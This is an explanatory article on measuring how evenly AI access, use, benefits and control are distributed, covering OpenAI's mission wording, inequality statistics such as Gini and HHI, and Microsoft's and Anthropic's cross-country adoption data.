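# Measuring how evenly the capabilities and benefits of AI are distributed

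## The goal of even distribution and the numbers that could test it

The distribution of artificial intelligence (AI) describes who can get AI systems, who uses them, who gains from them and who controls them. AI companies and governments often say that AI and its benefits should spread widely, and some companies now publish data on where people use their products. Economists have long had statistics for how unequally income is distributed and how few firms share a market, and these statistics also work for AI. Whether a given number is good depends on the goal. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has a well-known version of the goal of wide distribution, which it has reworded several times since 2015.

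Most of the data concern large language models, programs trained on huge bodies of text that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. They process and produce text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and companies usually bill developers by the token. Training and running the models takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, released or not. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model decides who may use it and on what terms.

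### How OpenAI worded the goal

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The company's website has that wording today, but some early copies end the sentence with "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted a press release with this ending on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same ending, taken from OpenAI's website a day later. The word "safely" makes safety, as well as feasibility, a limit on how widely AI should be distributed, and safety is still the usual argument for restricting the strongest models. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit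 $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), also dated launch day, 11 December, has the shorter wording, so it is unclear from these copies when the text changed, or whether two versions went out on the same day.

In June 2016 OpenAI (2016) published technical goals under a slightly different mission, which was to build safe AI and ensure that its benefits are "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI now aimed to distribute AI's benefits rather than AI itself. This goal is more demanding in one way, since people can have access to AI without benefiting from it. But it is also less strict, because a company could keep its systems to itself and share the benefits by paying out money.

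OpenAI's 2016 goals called for a metric of intelligence but not one of even distribution. Goal 1 was to measure progress with a "living metric" of how well an agent achieves its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. OpenAI conceded that such a metric is tricky to define but argued that it needed one to measure progress and focus its research. The lack of a metric for even distribution is easy to excuse in 2016, when OpenAI had hardly anything to distribute, but none of its later mission statements supplied one either.

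OpenAI promised on an early mission page, written when it had 60 full-time staff, that the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be distributed "widely and evenly". Its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", does not use the word "evenly". Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to use its influence for the benefit of all and to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

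The official mission statement kept the word "evenly" for longer. A US non-profit must describe its mission every year in a tax return called Form 990. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording for each tax year from 2016 to 2024 and shows edits in 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) has six changes in its headline but lists six versions, which makes five changes and agrees with Willison. "Widely and evenly" survived the first four edits and last appears in OpenAI's *Form 990* for tax year 2023, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on 13 November 2024. OpenAI's *Form 990* for tax year 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, shortens the mission to one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

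The short sentence repeats the mission in the 2018 charter almost word for word, so its wording predates the recapitalization that Taylor (2025), as chair of OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* three weeks before the signature. Under the recapitalization, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held equity in the for-profit business worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's explanation, as Gioino quotes it, is that the words changed "to serve the same goal". Willison and Gioino both focused on the loss of "safely" and passed over the loss of "evenly". Elsewhere in the same return, OpenAI still describes a commitment to make the benefit of AI "widely available and broadly beneficial", and cites the free release of its o1-mini model as evidence.

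*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, also aims to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" but does not set a goal of even distribution. The closest it comes is a call for "egalitarian principles" in key decisions about AI, which concerns who decides and leaves open how much AI each person gets.

### Wide, even, and even by which standard

Something is distributed widely if many people get it, and evenly if they get similar amounts. Suppose ten people share 100 units. If one has 91 and the others have one each, everyone has some, but the distribution is very uneven. If two have 50 each and eight have nothing, the distribution is narrow, though perfectly even among those who have any. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT has more than a billion users, which is about one person in eight worldwide. That figure measures how widely ChatGPT is used,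 and it would be the same if one user sent half of all the messages. Kowatek's *CEO Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely distributed* quotes an essay in which Altman makes a related distinction. He writes that technological progress tends to improve health and prosperity on average, but that "increasing equality does not seem technologically determined".

"Evenly" can mean equal amounts, equal opportunity, a guaranteed minimum or amounts in proportion to need, and OpenAI's leaders have invoked each of these at some point. The clearest example of equal amounts is an idea Altman suggested to the comedian Theo Von in July 2025. According to Moneywise's *Sam Altman wants 'universal extreme wealth' for all Americans*, if the world's AI systems produced 20 quintillion tokens a year, 12 quintillion would go to the market as usual and people would split the other 8 quintillion equally.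 With 8 billion people, each would get a billion tokens (Altman said a trillion) to use, sell or pool.

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) combines the other standards in one plan. Under this plan, everyone should be able to use AI "as much as they need", which is distribution in proportion to need. Everyone should also have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity AI creates, and everyone on Earth should get a personal AGI, which is a guaranteed minimum. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) is also based on the idea of a minimum, and expresses the hope that AI will "raise the floor for everyone" while raising the ceiling. If the ceiling rises faster than the floor, inequality grows even though the worst-off gain.

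The same data can therefore pass one test of even distribution and fail another. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures how many reasoning tokens ChatGPT Plus subscribers used, meaning the tokens a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. This fails a test of equal amounts but appears to pass a test of equal opportunity, since everyone in the sample had the same models and tools and some people chose to do more with them. Even equal opportunity is doubtful across countries because, as OpenAI notes, $20 a month is a larger share of income in a poor country. If the goal is a guaranteed minimum of access to a reasoning model, every subscriber has it, but the sample leaves out everyone who does not subscribe. The ratio also can't show whether people have as much as they need,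 because a programmer may need seven times what a florist needs, or the florist may have uses for AI that nobody has pointed out.

### From availability to control

Several steps lie between an AI system existing and a person being better off or having a say in it, and each step has its own measurements.

| Link | Meaning | A number for it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | A person could use the system, given where they live, what language they speak and what they can pay | Price of a subscription divided by income |
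| Use | The person does use it | User share: the percentage of a population that used a generative AI product in a stated period |
| Depth of use | How much the person uses it, for what and how successfully | Messages or tokens per user |
| Benefit | What the person gains, directly or through others | Hours saved, wages, test scores |
| Control | Who owns the systems and decides how they run | Shares of compute, equity or votes |

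Even distribution at one step does not guarantee it at the next, because each step depends on new factors. Whether people use a tool that is available to them depends on their knowledge, their habits and whether they have a reason to use it. OpenAI found that among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise every month, on accounts their employers paid for, 19% had never tried data analysis and 12% had never tried search.

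Between use and depth, differences can multiply or cancel. Say that 60% of people in one country use AI and 20% in another. If each user in the first country also sends three times as many messages, the gap per resident is nine to one. If users in the second country send three times as many, it vanishes. OpenAI keeps these quantities apart: in its economic plan for the European Union, OpenAI (2026) measures breadth by the share of the population that uses ChatGPT on any plan and depth by the reasoning tokens of the median Plus user. The two can give very different leaders. In the worldwide data, Singapore and the Netherlands come out ahead on breadth, while Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest average use of reasoning. I would not read much into the second list, though, had one to choose between them

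The few people who pay $20 a month in a poor country are probably much keener users than their neighbours, as OpenAI itself warns. A count of users also doesn't show how much the heaviest users consume. According to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), one person at OpenAI goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. Over a year, that is 1,200 times the equal share in Altman's thought experiment.

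Reasoning tokens measure depth of use by the model's effort, which may not match the benefit to the user. A short answer about a drug interaction may be worth more than a night of generated code that nobody runs. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but this is a correlation in self-reported data, and people whose jobs suit AI would both use it more and save more time. Benefit can also reach people who never use the product. OpenAI gives the example of a Dutch general practitioner who estimates that ChatGPT saves her a third of her time. She is a single user, but her clinics serve about 4,300 patients, so in this case very uneven use could coexist with fairly even benefit.

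Control is a separate matter, since everyone in a country could gain equally from a service that one foreign company runs and can withdraw. In the conversation with Von, Altman granted that much of the value of AI's discoveries would flow to "cluster owners" like OpenAI, the owners of the big data centres. People disagree about whether wide access spreads power despite this.

### Gaps, ratios and the usage index

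The simplest way to compare two groups is to subtract or to divide:

absolute gap = a − b

ratio = a / b

The ratio and the gap between two countries' user shares can move in opposite directions. Suppose the share rises from 20% to 60% in a rich country and from 1% to 10% in a poor one. The poor country is catching up as measured by the ratio, which falls from 20 to 6, but falling behind as measured by the gap, which grows from 19 to 50 percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, so reporting only one favors one conclusion over the other.

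Published figures often allow a comparison of ratios or of absolute gaps, but not both. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) charts the growth of weekly users by region, each relative to its own level in July 2023. Growth was fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations score that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. This implies that ratios between the groups shrank. The chart does not give the levels, so readers cannot calculate the size of the gap.

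Ranks give even less information because they don't show how large the gaps between countries are. OpenAI called credible measurement "part of public infrastructure" when it launched its public usage data in February 2026, yet the world map in its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, only ranks countries by messages per person. Three countries with 100, 99 and 98 messages per person get the same ranks as three with 100, 10 and 1.

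A usage index compares each place with the average instead of with one other place:

usage index = (place's share of total use) / (place's share of the working-age population)

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced an index that divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A place with 2% of the use and 4% of the working-age population scores 0.5, and a score of 1 means use in proportion to population. Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Dividing one score by another compares use per working-age person, which was 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. The United States had the largest share of Claude use, 21.6%, but a big country can have a big share without its people using AI much, so the adjustment for population matters a great deal. The index can also be calculated within a country.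 In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the top five US states had about half of the country's use and 38% of its working-age population, which gives them a combined score of 1.3.

The index measures each country's use relative to the world's. If use doubles everywhere, no score changes, and if a country's use grows more slowly than the world's, its score falls even as more of its people take up AI. The index also covers only one company's product, so a low score may just mean that people prefer a competitor's.

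### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient takes in everybody at once. It starts from the Lorenz curve. Line people up from the one with least to the one with most, and for each point along the line plot the share of the total that everyone up to there holds. If all have the same, the plot is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the amounts, the further the curve sags below it. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. An equivalent formula uses the differences between all pairs of people:

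G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

where xᵢ is the amount person i has, n the number of people and μ the average amount.

If four people send 0, 1, 2 and 7 messages a day, the least active quarter sends 0% of the total, the least active half 10%, and the least active three quarters 30%. The differences between the six pairs add up to 22, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 44. The average is 2.5, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 2.5 = 80, and G is 0.55. If everyone sends the same number of messages, G is 0. If one person sends them all, G is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 for four people and nearly 1 for a country.

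Altman's token scheme illustrates the formula. Giving everybody a billion tokens leaves the differences between people's holdings unchanged but raises the average holding from 1.5 billion (the market's 12 quintillion spread over 8 billion people) to 2.5 billion. The Gini coefficient therefore falls to 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of what the market alone would produce. If the market allocation had a Gini of 0.9, the combined allocation would have a Gini of 0.54, which is a large improvement but still far from even. This calculation assumes that nobody sells their share.

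The Gini coefficient compresses a whole curve into one figure, so very different distributions can have the same coefficient. Suppose two towns each have a million people. In Northtown, half the residents have no AI and the other half share it equally. In Southtown, one resident has half of all the AI and everyone else shares the rest equally. Both towns have a Gini of 0.5, so the coefficient can't be used to tell exclusion, the concern in Northtown, from concentrated power, the concern in Southtown.

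### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) does tell the two towns apart. It is the sum of the squared shares of all holders:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Competition authorities usually enter the shares as percentages, which gives 3,800 out of 10,000. If these firms owned a stock of chips in the same proportions, 0.38 would be the chance that two chips picked at random, with replacement, belong to the same firm.

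The inverse, 1/HHI, is the "effective number" of holders. If N holders each have a share of 1/N, the HHI is 1/N and its inverse is N. If the shares are unequal, the inverse is the number of equal holders that would give the same HHI, in this case 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Northtown has an effective number of 500,000 and Southtown about 4.

The HHI depends on how completely the holders are listed. By Gioino's figures, after OpenAI's recapitalization Microsoft owned 27% of the business, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. Treating that 47% as a single holder gives an HHI of 0.36, or 2.8 effective owners, while treating it as thousands of tiny stakes gives 0.14, or about 7. A share of equity also isn't the same as a share of control, since Taylor wrote that the non-profit remained in control of the for-profit with its minority stake.

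### People, countries or firms

All of these statistics require choosing whether to compare countries, people or firms, and the choice can reverse the result. For example, two countries could each have 100 people and 100 units of AI use, with everyone using one unit in the first country and one person using all 100 in the second. Use is perfectly even by country, because both countries have a usage index of 1 and the Gini coefficient between them is 0. But the Gini coefficient across all 200 people is 0.74. If all 200 units run through one company's models, the HHI by firm is 1, the highest possible value, however use is divided among people.

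Weighting raises the same difficulty, though less obviously. Counting each country once gives Singapore the same weight as India, which has more than two hundred times as many people. If Indians began to use AI at the world's average rate, a Gini coefficient that weights countries by population would drop sharply, but an unweighted one would barely change.

The data usually use a proxy for people, such as accounts. The figures in OpenAI's Signals cover accounts on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but exclude enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, so a programmer who does all their AI work through an employer is not counted.

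## How many people use AI in each country

An AI company can count its own accounts and conversations, but many people have several accounts and use several companies' products. Microsoft can measure use across companies because most personal computers run its Windows operating system, which can register visits to any company's chatbot. It uses these records to estimate the share of people who use AI in each of 147 countries and territories. According to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, Microsoft's estimates published in September put the share of the world's working-age population (people aged 15 to 64) who used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026 at 18.8%. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, Singapore followed with 64.3%, and Thailand had 13.4%.

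### From Windows records to a user share

Microsoft's researchers observe only some computer users and extrapolate to everybody else. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method, which multiplies three quantities:

user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer) × (mobile factor)

The share of Microsoft users who use AI comes from telemetry, the diagnostic data that Windows sends to Microsoft unless the user opts out. The researchers look for visits to 19 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and several Chinese and Russian chatbots. They exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, because people who rarely use the computer may use chatbots on another device, and including them would lower the share.

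In parts of Europe most users opt out. When a country's opt-in rate α is below the world average ᾱ, the researchers mix the country's figure with the world's:

adjusted figure = (α/ᾱ) × country's figure + (1 − α/ᾱ) × world's figure

If people in a country opt in to sharing their data half as often as the average, the country's own data get half the weight and the global average gets the other half. For example, if 40% of people in the country's data use AI and the global average is 20%, the estimate becomes 30%. This reduces noise in the estimates but makes countries look more alike than they are. It probably understates AI use in European countries where many people use AI but few share their data.

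To estimate how many people have a computer, the researchers count the Windows devices active in a month, divide by Windows' share of the country's computers and tablets, and divide again by the working-age population. They then rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The formula therefore uses a relative score rather than the actual percentage of people with a computer. The researchers chose 0.1 because estimated AI use in some poor countries would otherwise have been implausibly low. If they had chosen 0.05, the estimate for the lowest country would be about half as high. The choice affects the poorest countries most, so it also affects comparisons between rich and poor countries.

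Windows data doesn't cover what people do on their phones, so Misra and colleagues have to estimate phone use. They take the web analytics firm StatCounter's estimates of how each country's web traffic divides between phones and computers, and assume that AI use divides the same way. Suppose 40% of Microsoft users in a country use AI and the device factor is 0.5, so that 20% of people use AI on a computer. If phones and computers have equal traffic, the researchers assume that 20% also use AI on a phone. They treat phone use and computer use as independent, so they subtract an overlap of 20% × 20% = 4% and get a user share of 36%. But people who use AI on a computer are more likely than others to use it on a phone. If the two groups were exactly the same people, the user share would be only 20%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger than they assume, and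 expect their method to give a slight overestimate.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

The method is least reliable for people who own a phone but no computer. They never appear in Windows data, so Microsoft infers their behaviour from the computer owners around them. Those owners are likely to be richer and better educated, which would overstate AI use. But if a country's ratio of mobile to desktop traffic is more than 1.8 times the average for its region, the researchers use the regional average instead, which lowers the estimate for the countries that depend most on phones. It is unclear which error is larger.

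Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimates. The others have too few people or too little Windows traffic, so the researchers give them a regional average. This group includes Nigeria, Africa's most populous country. In the 2025 data, Nigeria, Ghana, Mali, Niger and Sierra Leone all have a user share of 8.71%, so the data cannot show how AI use differs among them.

Misra and colleagues also warn that their data are limited in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. China matters most because it has nearly a quarter of the Global South's working-age population. An error of five percentage points in China's user share would move the South's average by more than one point, which is more than the South gained in the second quarter of 2026. The researchers estimate that China's user share rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a free chatbot in January 2025.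 The limited data make the size of that increase doubtful, though a surge is easy to believe.

Microsoft's reports list internet penetration among the adjustments, but the formula in the paper has no term for it. Internet access affects the estimate only indirectly, for example through the number of computers in use.

In 2026 Microsoft also switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures. The switch somewhat understates growth if the user share counts everyone who used AI at any time in the period, because a shorter period includes fewer occasional users. It matters less if the share is an average of monthly figures. Either way, a gain between two half-years covers more time than a gain between two quarters, so the two aren't directly comparable.

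Microsoft's estimate of overall AI use is probably too low. It puts usage at 18.8% of the world's roughly 5.3 billion working-age people, or about a billion users of all AI products together. That billion includes around 200 million people in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, yet OpenAI reported more than a billion users for ChatGPT alone in August 2026. Duplicate accounts and users outside the age range could explain part of the mismatch. Comparisons between countries would still hold if the estimates were too low by the same factor everywhere, but the problems with phones and small samples make that unlikely.

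### Is the gap between North and South widening?

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of rich industrial countries, which includes Japan, South Korea and Israel, and a Global South of developing countries. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) is subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide", and its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) finds that the gap "continues to widen". The table adds the second-quarter figures from RYT9, along with three measures of inequality calculated from the user shares.

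| Period | North | South | World | Gap (points) | Ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 0.106 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 0.106 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 0.111 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 0.109 |

The Gini coefficient requires the size of each group, which the table implies. The world's user share is an average of the two groups' shares, weighted by population, and it comes out right if the North has about 20.5% of the working-age population. For two groups, the formula simplifies to:

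G = w(1 − w)(N − S)/W

where w is the North's share of the population, and N, S and W are the user shares of the North, the South and the world. In the second quarter of 2026, the North had 20.5% of the people and 31.4% of the users, and G is the difference, 0.109. This calculation treats everyone in a group as having the group's average, so it leaves out all the inequality within the North and within the South.

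The gap in percentage points grew by more than 25% in about a year, while the ratio and the Gini coefficient hardly changed. The slight rise in the ratio would disappear if China's true user share in the latest quarter were just over one percentage point higher than Microsoft's estimate. "Widening" is therefore an accurate description only of the percentage-point gap.

Microsoft also measures the speed of adoption in percentage points. It reports that adoption in the North grew nearly twice as fast as in the South in the second half of 2025, and more than twice as fast in the following quarter. Relative to each group's starting level, adoption grew by 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South in the second half of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the South grew faster in relative terms, by 5.2% against 4.7%, but the gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points.

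A widening gap is normal at this stage. Even if everyone eventually adopts a technology, the gap starts at zero, when nobody has it, and has to grow before it can shrink. Fewer than 30% of people use AI even in the North, so it is too early to tell from the growing gap whether the South will catch up.

The delay between the groups may be easier to interpret than the gap in points. The South gained 3.1 points in about a year. At that pace, it would need more than two further years to reach 22.9%, the North's level in the first half of 2025, which would put it more than three years behind. This is only an extrapolation. If the delay shrank, the South would be catching up, even while the gap in points grew.

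Which countries seem to be doing well also depends on the measure. In January, Microsoft ranked countries by percentage points gained, and the ten largest gains were all in high-income economies. In May it ranked them by percentage growth, and twelve of the fifteen fastest-growing economies were in Asia, including Laos, Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia. Cambodia's user share grew by 25% from the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but it started so low that this added only about 1.1 points. The United Arab Emirates' share grew by 18%, which added 10.7 points. South Korea did well on both lists, which Microsoft attributes partly to models having become much better at Korean.

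Ranks can mislead more than either measure. According to ifeng's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), user share in the United States reached 33.0%, up from 31.3% a quarter earlier, a larger gain than the world's. The country's rank stayed at 21st because other countries gained too, but the headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) suggests that Americans had stopped taking up AI.

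The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports that a United Nations panel took up the same concern in July 2026 and proposed a shared framework for responsible AI development as adoption grows unevenly across the world. Every measure in Microsoft's series shows that adoption is uneven, with people in the North 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South. The series provides much weaker evidence that adoption is becoming more uneven.

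### Income and internet access

People in richer countries use AI more. Misra and colleagues find a correlation of 0.83 between countries' ranks by user share and their ranks by GDP per person, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But Jordan had a user share of 25% with a GDP of about $4,500 per person, while Japan had 17% with about $34,000. Part of the correlation comes from the method. The formula for estimating AI use multiplies by a measure of computers per person, which is higher in richer countries, so the estimates would rise with income even if computer owners everywhere used AI at the same rate.

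Anthropic's data on Claude have no such term and still show a strong link with income. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that 1% more GDP per person goes with 0.7% more Claude use per person. If this holds at all income levels, a country with ten times another's GDP per person has about five times the Claude use per person (10 to the power of 0.7). Claude use would then be very unequal between countries, but less unequal than income.

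This is a correlation, and income may partly stand in for other things, such as the kinds of work people do. Within the United States, where everyone has the same products and prices, Anthropic found that income predicts use less clearly. The share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in use per person between states, and a 1% higher share goes with 0.36% more use per person. Rich countries also tend to have more programmers, so the national figure doesn't show how much AI use would rise if a country became richer.

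Internet access explains a good part of the difference between North and South. According to Microsoft's first-quarter report, 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South have internet access. Dividing user share by internet access gives about 31 AI users per 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and the newly connected used AI as much as Southerners who are already online, the South's user share would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing roughly half of the 12.1-point gap. Digital skills may be one reason for the rest of the gap, since Microsoft reports that 70.1% of people have them in the North and 48.2% in the South.

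Misra and colleagues conclude that in the countries where the fewest people are online, the primary barrier to AI use is access, not a lack of demand. Among countries with their own estimates, an average of 23% of people online used AI in the 15 with the lowest internet access, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Pakistan the figure was 33%.

I expect the true role of access to be smaller, because the first people online in a poor country are unlikely to be typical. They tend to live in cities and have more schooling than the rest of the population, and Misra and colleagues caution that later users may take up AI more slowly. The estimates are also least reliable where internet access is low. In the paper's full table, 55% of Burundians with internet access use AI, compared with 46% of Norwegians with access. This happens because the researchers assign Burundi the average user share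 of East Africa, then divide it by Burundi's own very low internet access. This error doesn't affect the 15 countries in the comparison, but the minimum device factor of 0.1 may still inflate some of their figures.

### Why the rankings disagree

Dividing Microsoft's user share for a country by the user share for the world gives a counterpart to Anthropic's usage index, but one that covers users of any AI product. The table compares this ratio for the first half of 2025 with the index Anthropic introduced later that year.

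| Country | User share | User share relative to world | Claude usage index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 33.9% | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Australia | 34.5% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| New Zealand | 37.6% | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Canada | 33.5% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| India | 14.2% | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Israel ranks first by Claude use and twelfth by user share, and South Korea ranks fifth and twenty-fifth. The two measures differ even more in the size of the gaps they show between countries. A working-age person in Singapore is about seven times as likely to use AI as one in Nigeria, but uses Claude 23 times as much. India is close to the world average by user share and far below it by Claude use.

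The main reason is that Microsoft counts people and Anthropic counts conversations. In Microsoft's figures, a programmer who consults Claude fifty times a day counts the same as someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, but in Anthropic's the programmer counts far more. Claude's users also differ from other people who use AI. About a third of conversations on Claude's website are about computing and mathematics, so countries with a large software industry are likely to score high.

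Anthropic's index leaves out people who use competing products, and those people are spread unevenly across countries. By Microsoft's estimates, DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, and people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Anthropic's index would be low in these places even if many people there used AI. Microsoft's figures include DeepSeek, but some of DeepSeek's highest estimated shares are in countries where Microsoft says its data are limited.

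OpenAI's figures give yet another ranking. Singapore and the Netherlands have the largest shares of people using ChatGPT, but the Netherlands is ninth in Microsoft's ranking. OpenAI's Signals data rank countries by messages per person, which depends on both how many people use ChatGPT and how much each of them writes. The growth of ChatGPT use since July 2023 implies that the ratio of use in rich countries to use in poor ones shrank, whereas Microsoft's ratio has been flat since 2025. Both could be right if poorer countries gained quickly on richer ones in the first two years and then only kept pace.

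A few heavy users can push a small country to the top of a ranking. Misra and colleagues suspect this happened in a World Bank ranking by ChatGPT traffic per internet user, in which Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis rank highest. Microsoft avoids this problem by counting users rather than traffic and by grouping very small countries into regions, so it has no separate figures for those countries.

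Surveys would settle some of these disagreements, because they can include people who only have a phone and cover every product. But few surveys use the same questions in many countries. Misra and colleagues cite a 2024 Pew Research Center finding that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT, and note that comparable surveys are scarce elsewhere. Even this figure is hard to compare with Microsoft's 26.3% for the United States in the first half of 2025, because Pew asked whether people had ever used one product, while Microsoft estimates how many used any product in a given period.

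Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and the World Bank all find high AI use in Singapore, and Microsoft ranks much of sub-Saharan Africa near the bottom, so the broad pattern is fairly reliable. The order of countries in between depends heavily on which organization's data is used.

### Convergence between US states

Anthropic found that Claude use became more even across US states between August and November 2025, with the Gini coefficient of the usage index falling from 0.37 to 0.32. The coefficient weights each state equally, so the District of Columbia, which Anthropic treats as a state, counts as much as California. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that use per person could become equal across states in two to five years.

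The estimate comes from a simple model in which every state's index moves towards 1:

ln(index now) = β × ln(index three months earlier)

If β is 1, nothing changes, and the further it is below 1, the faster the states converge. Comparing August with November gave a β of about 0.77. At that rate, a state with an index of 2 would fall to 1.7 after three months and 1.5 after six. In this model, the states never become exactly equal, so Anthropic calculated how long it takes for 90% of the difference (in logarithms) to disappear. With a β of 0.77, this takes a little over two years, by which time a state that began at 2 would have an index of 1.07.

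Random error can make convergence look faster than it is. Anthropic works from a sample of conversations, and a state that scores too high by chance in August will probably score lower in November, even if nothing has changed there. To correct for this, Anthropic predicted each state's August index from its mix of occupations, which sampling error doesn't affect, and used the prediction in the model. The estimates of β rose to 0.86 and 0.89, depending on whether larger states got more weight, which implies that convergence would take roughly four to five years. These estimates were less precise, and the 0.86 was not statistically distinguishable from no convergence.

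The model also assumes that all states will eventually reach the same level of use. Anthropic's own finding about occupations makes this doubtful. If programmers use Claude more than farmers, states with many programmers should keep a higher index as long as their workforces differ, and states should stop converging well before they reach parity.

Anthropic (2026) updated its estimates in March with a sample from February. According to Business Data Solutions' summary, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), the Gini coefficient across states had fallen further, to 0.29, but the pace had slowed. With three more months of data, the estimated time to parity was now five to nine years, whereas the upper limit of the earlier estimate had been five years. The main text of Anthropic's next report, which uses data from the spring of 2026, covers daily patterns of use, the kinds of output people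 get from Claude, and a survey of users. It gives no estimate of the time to parity and no usage index by state or country.

Anthropic described the spread of AI use in its original estimate as roughly ten times faster than that of important 20th-century technologies. Its benchmark is a 2025 study by Kalanyi and colleagues, who found that hiring for jobs related to a new technology takes around 50 years to spread across the country. Part of the tenfold difference may come from comparing use with hiring, which spreads more slowly. An employer in Wyoming needs a business that can employ AI engineers before advertising for them, while anyone there with a browser can open Claude.

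### Having a technology and using it heavily

In January, Anthropic saw no sign that countries with low Claude use were catching up or that countries with high use were pulling away. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the March report, the Gini coefficient across countries had since risen from 0.46 to 0.50, and the top 20 countries' share of use per person had grown from 45% to 48%.

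Economists have seen similar patterns with earlier technologies. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) studied 25 technologies from the last two centuries, ranging from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. They separately measured how long after its invention each technology reached a country and how intensively the country then used it. The gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries shrank a great deal over that period, but the gap in intensity of use grew. They find that the growing gap in use accounts for much of the divergence in incomes during the 20th century.

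AI has spread to countries faster than any technology in Comin and Mestieri's data. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by mid-2025 Microsoft had user estimates, its own or regional, for 147 economies. Countries therefore differ little in when AI arrived, and almost all the remaining inequality is in intensity, as Comin and Mestieri use the word. Intensity includes both how many people in a country use AI, which user share measures, and how much each of them uses it, which user share leaves out.

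The available data suggest that the gap in how many people use AI may be changing differently from the gap in how much each user uses it. From the second half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the ratio of the North's user share to the South's rose only from 1.75 to 1.79, while Claude use per person became clearly more concentrated in the leading countries. This pattern could come from heavier use by people who already used AI, or from Claude becoming more popular among programmers in rich countries, with no change in how much other people there use AI. Distinguishing these explanations would require figures on use per user in each country across all the main products, which no company can compile from its own records.

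## Who uses AI within countries, and how much they use it

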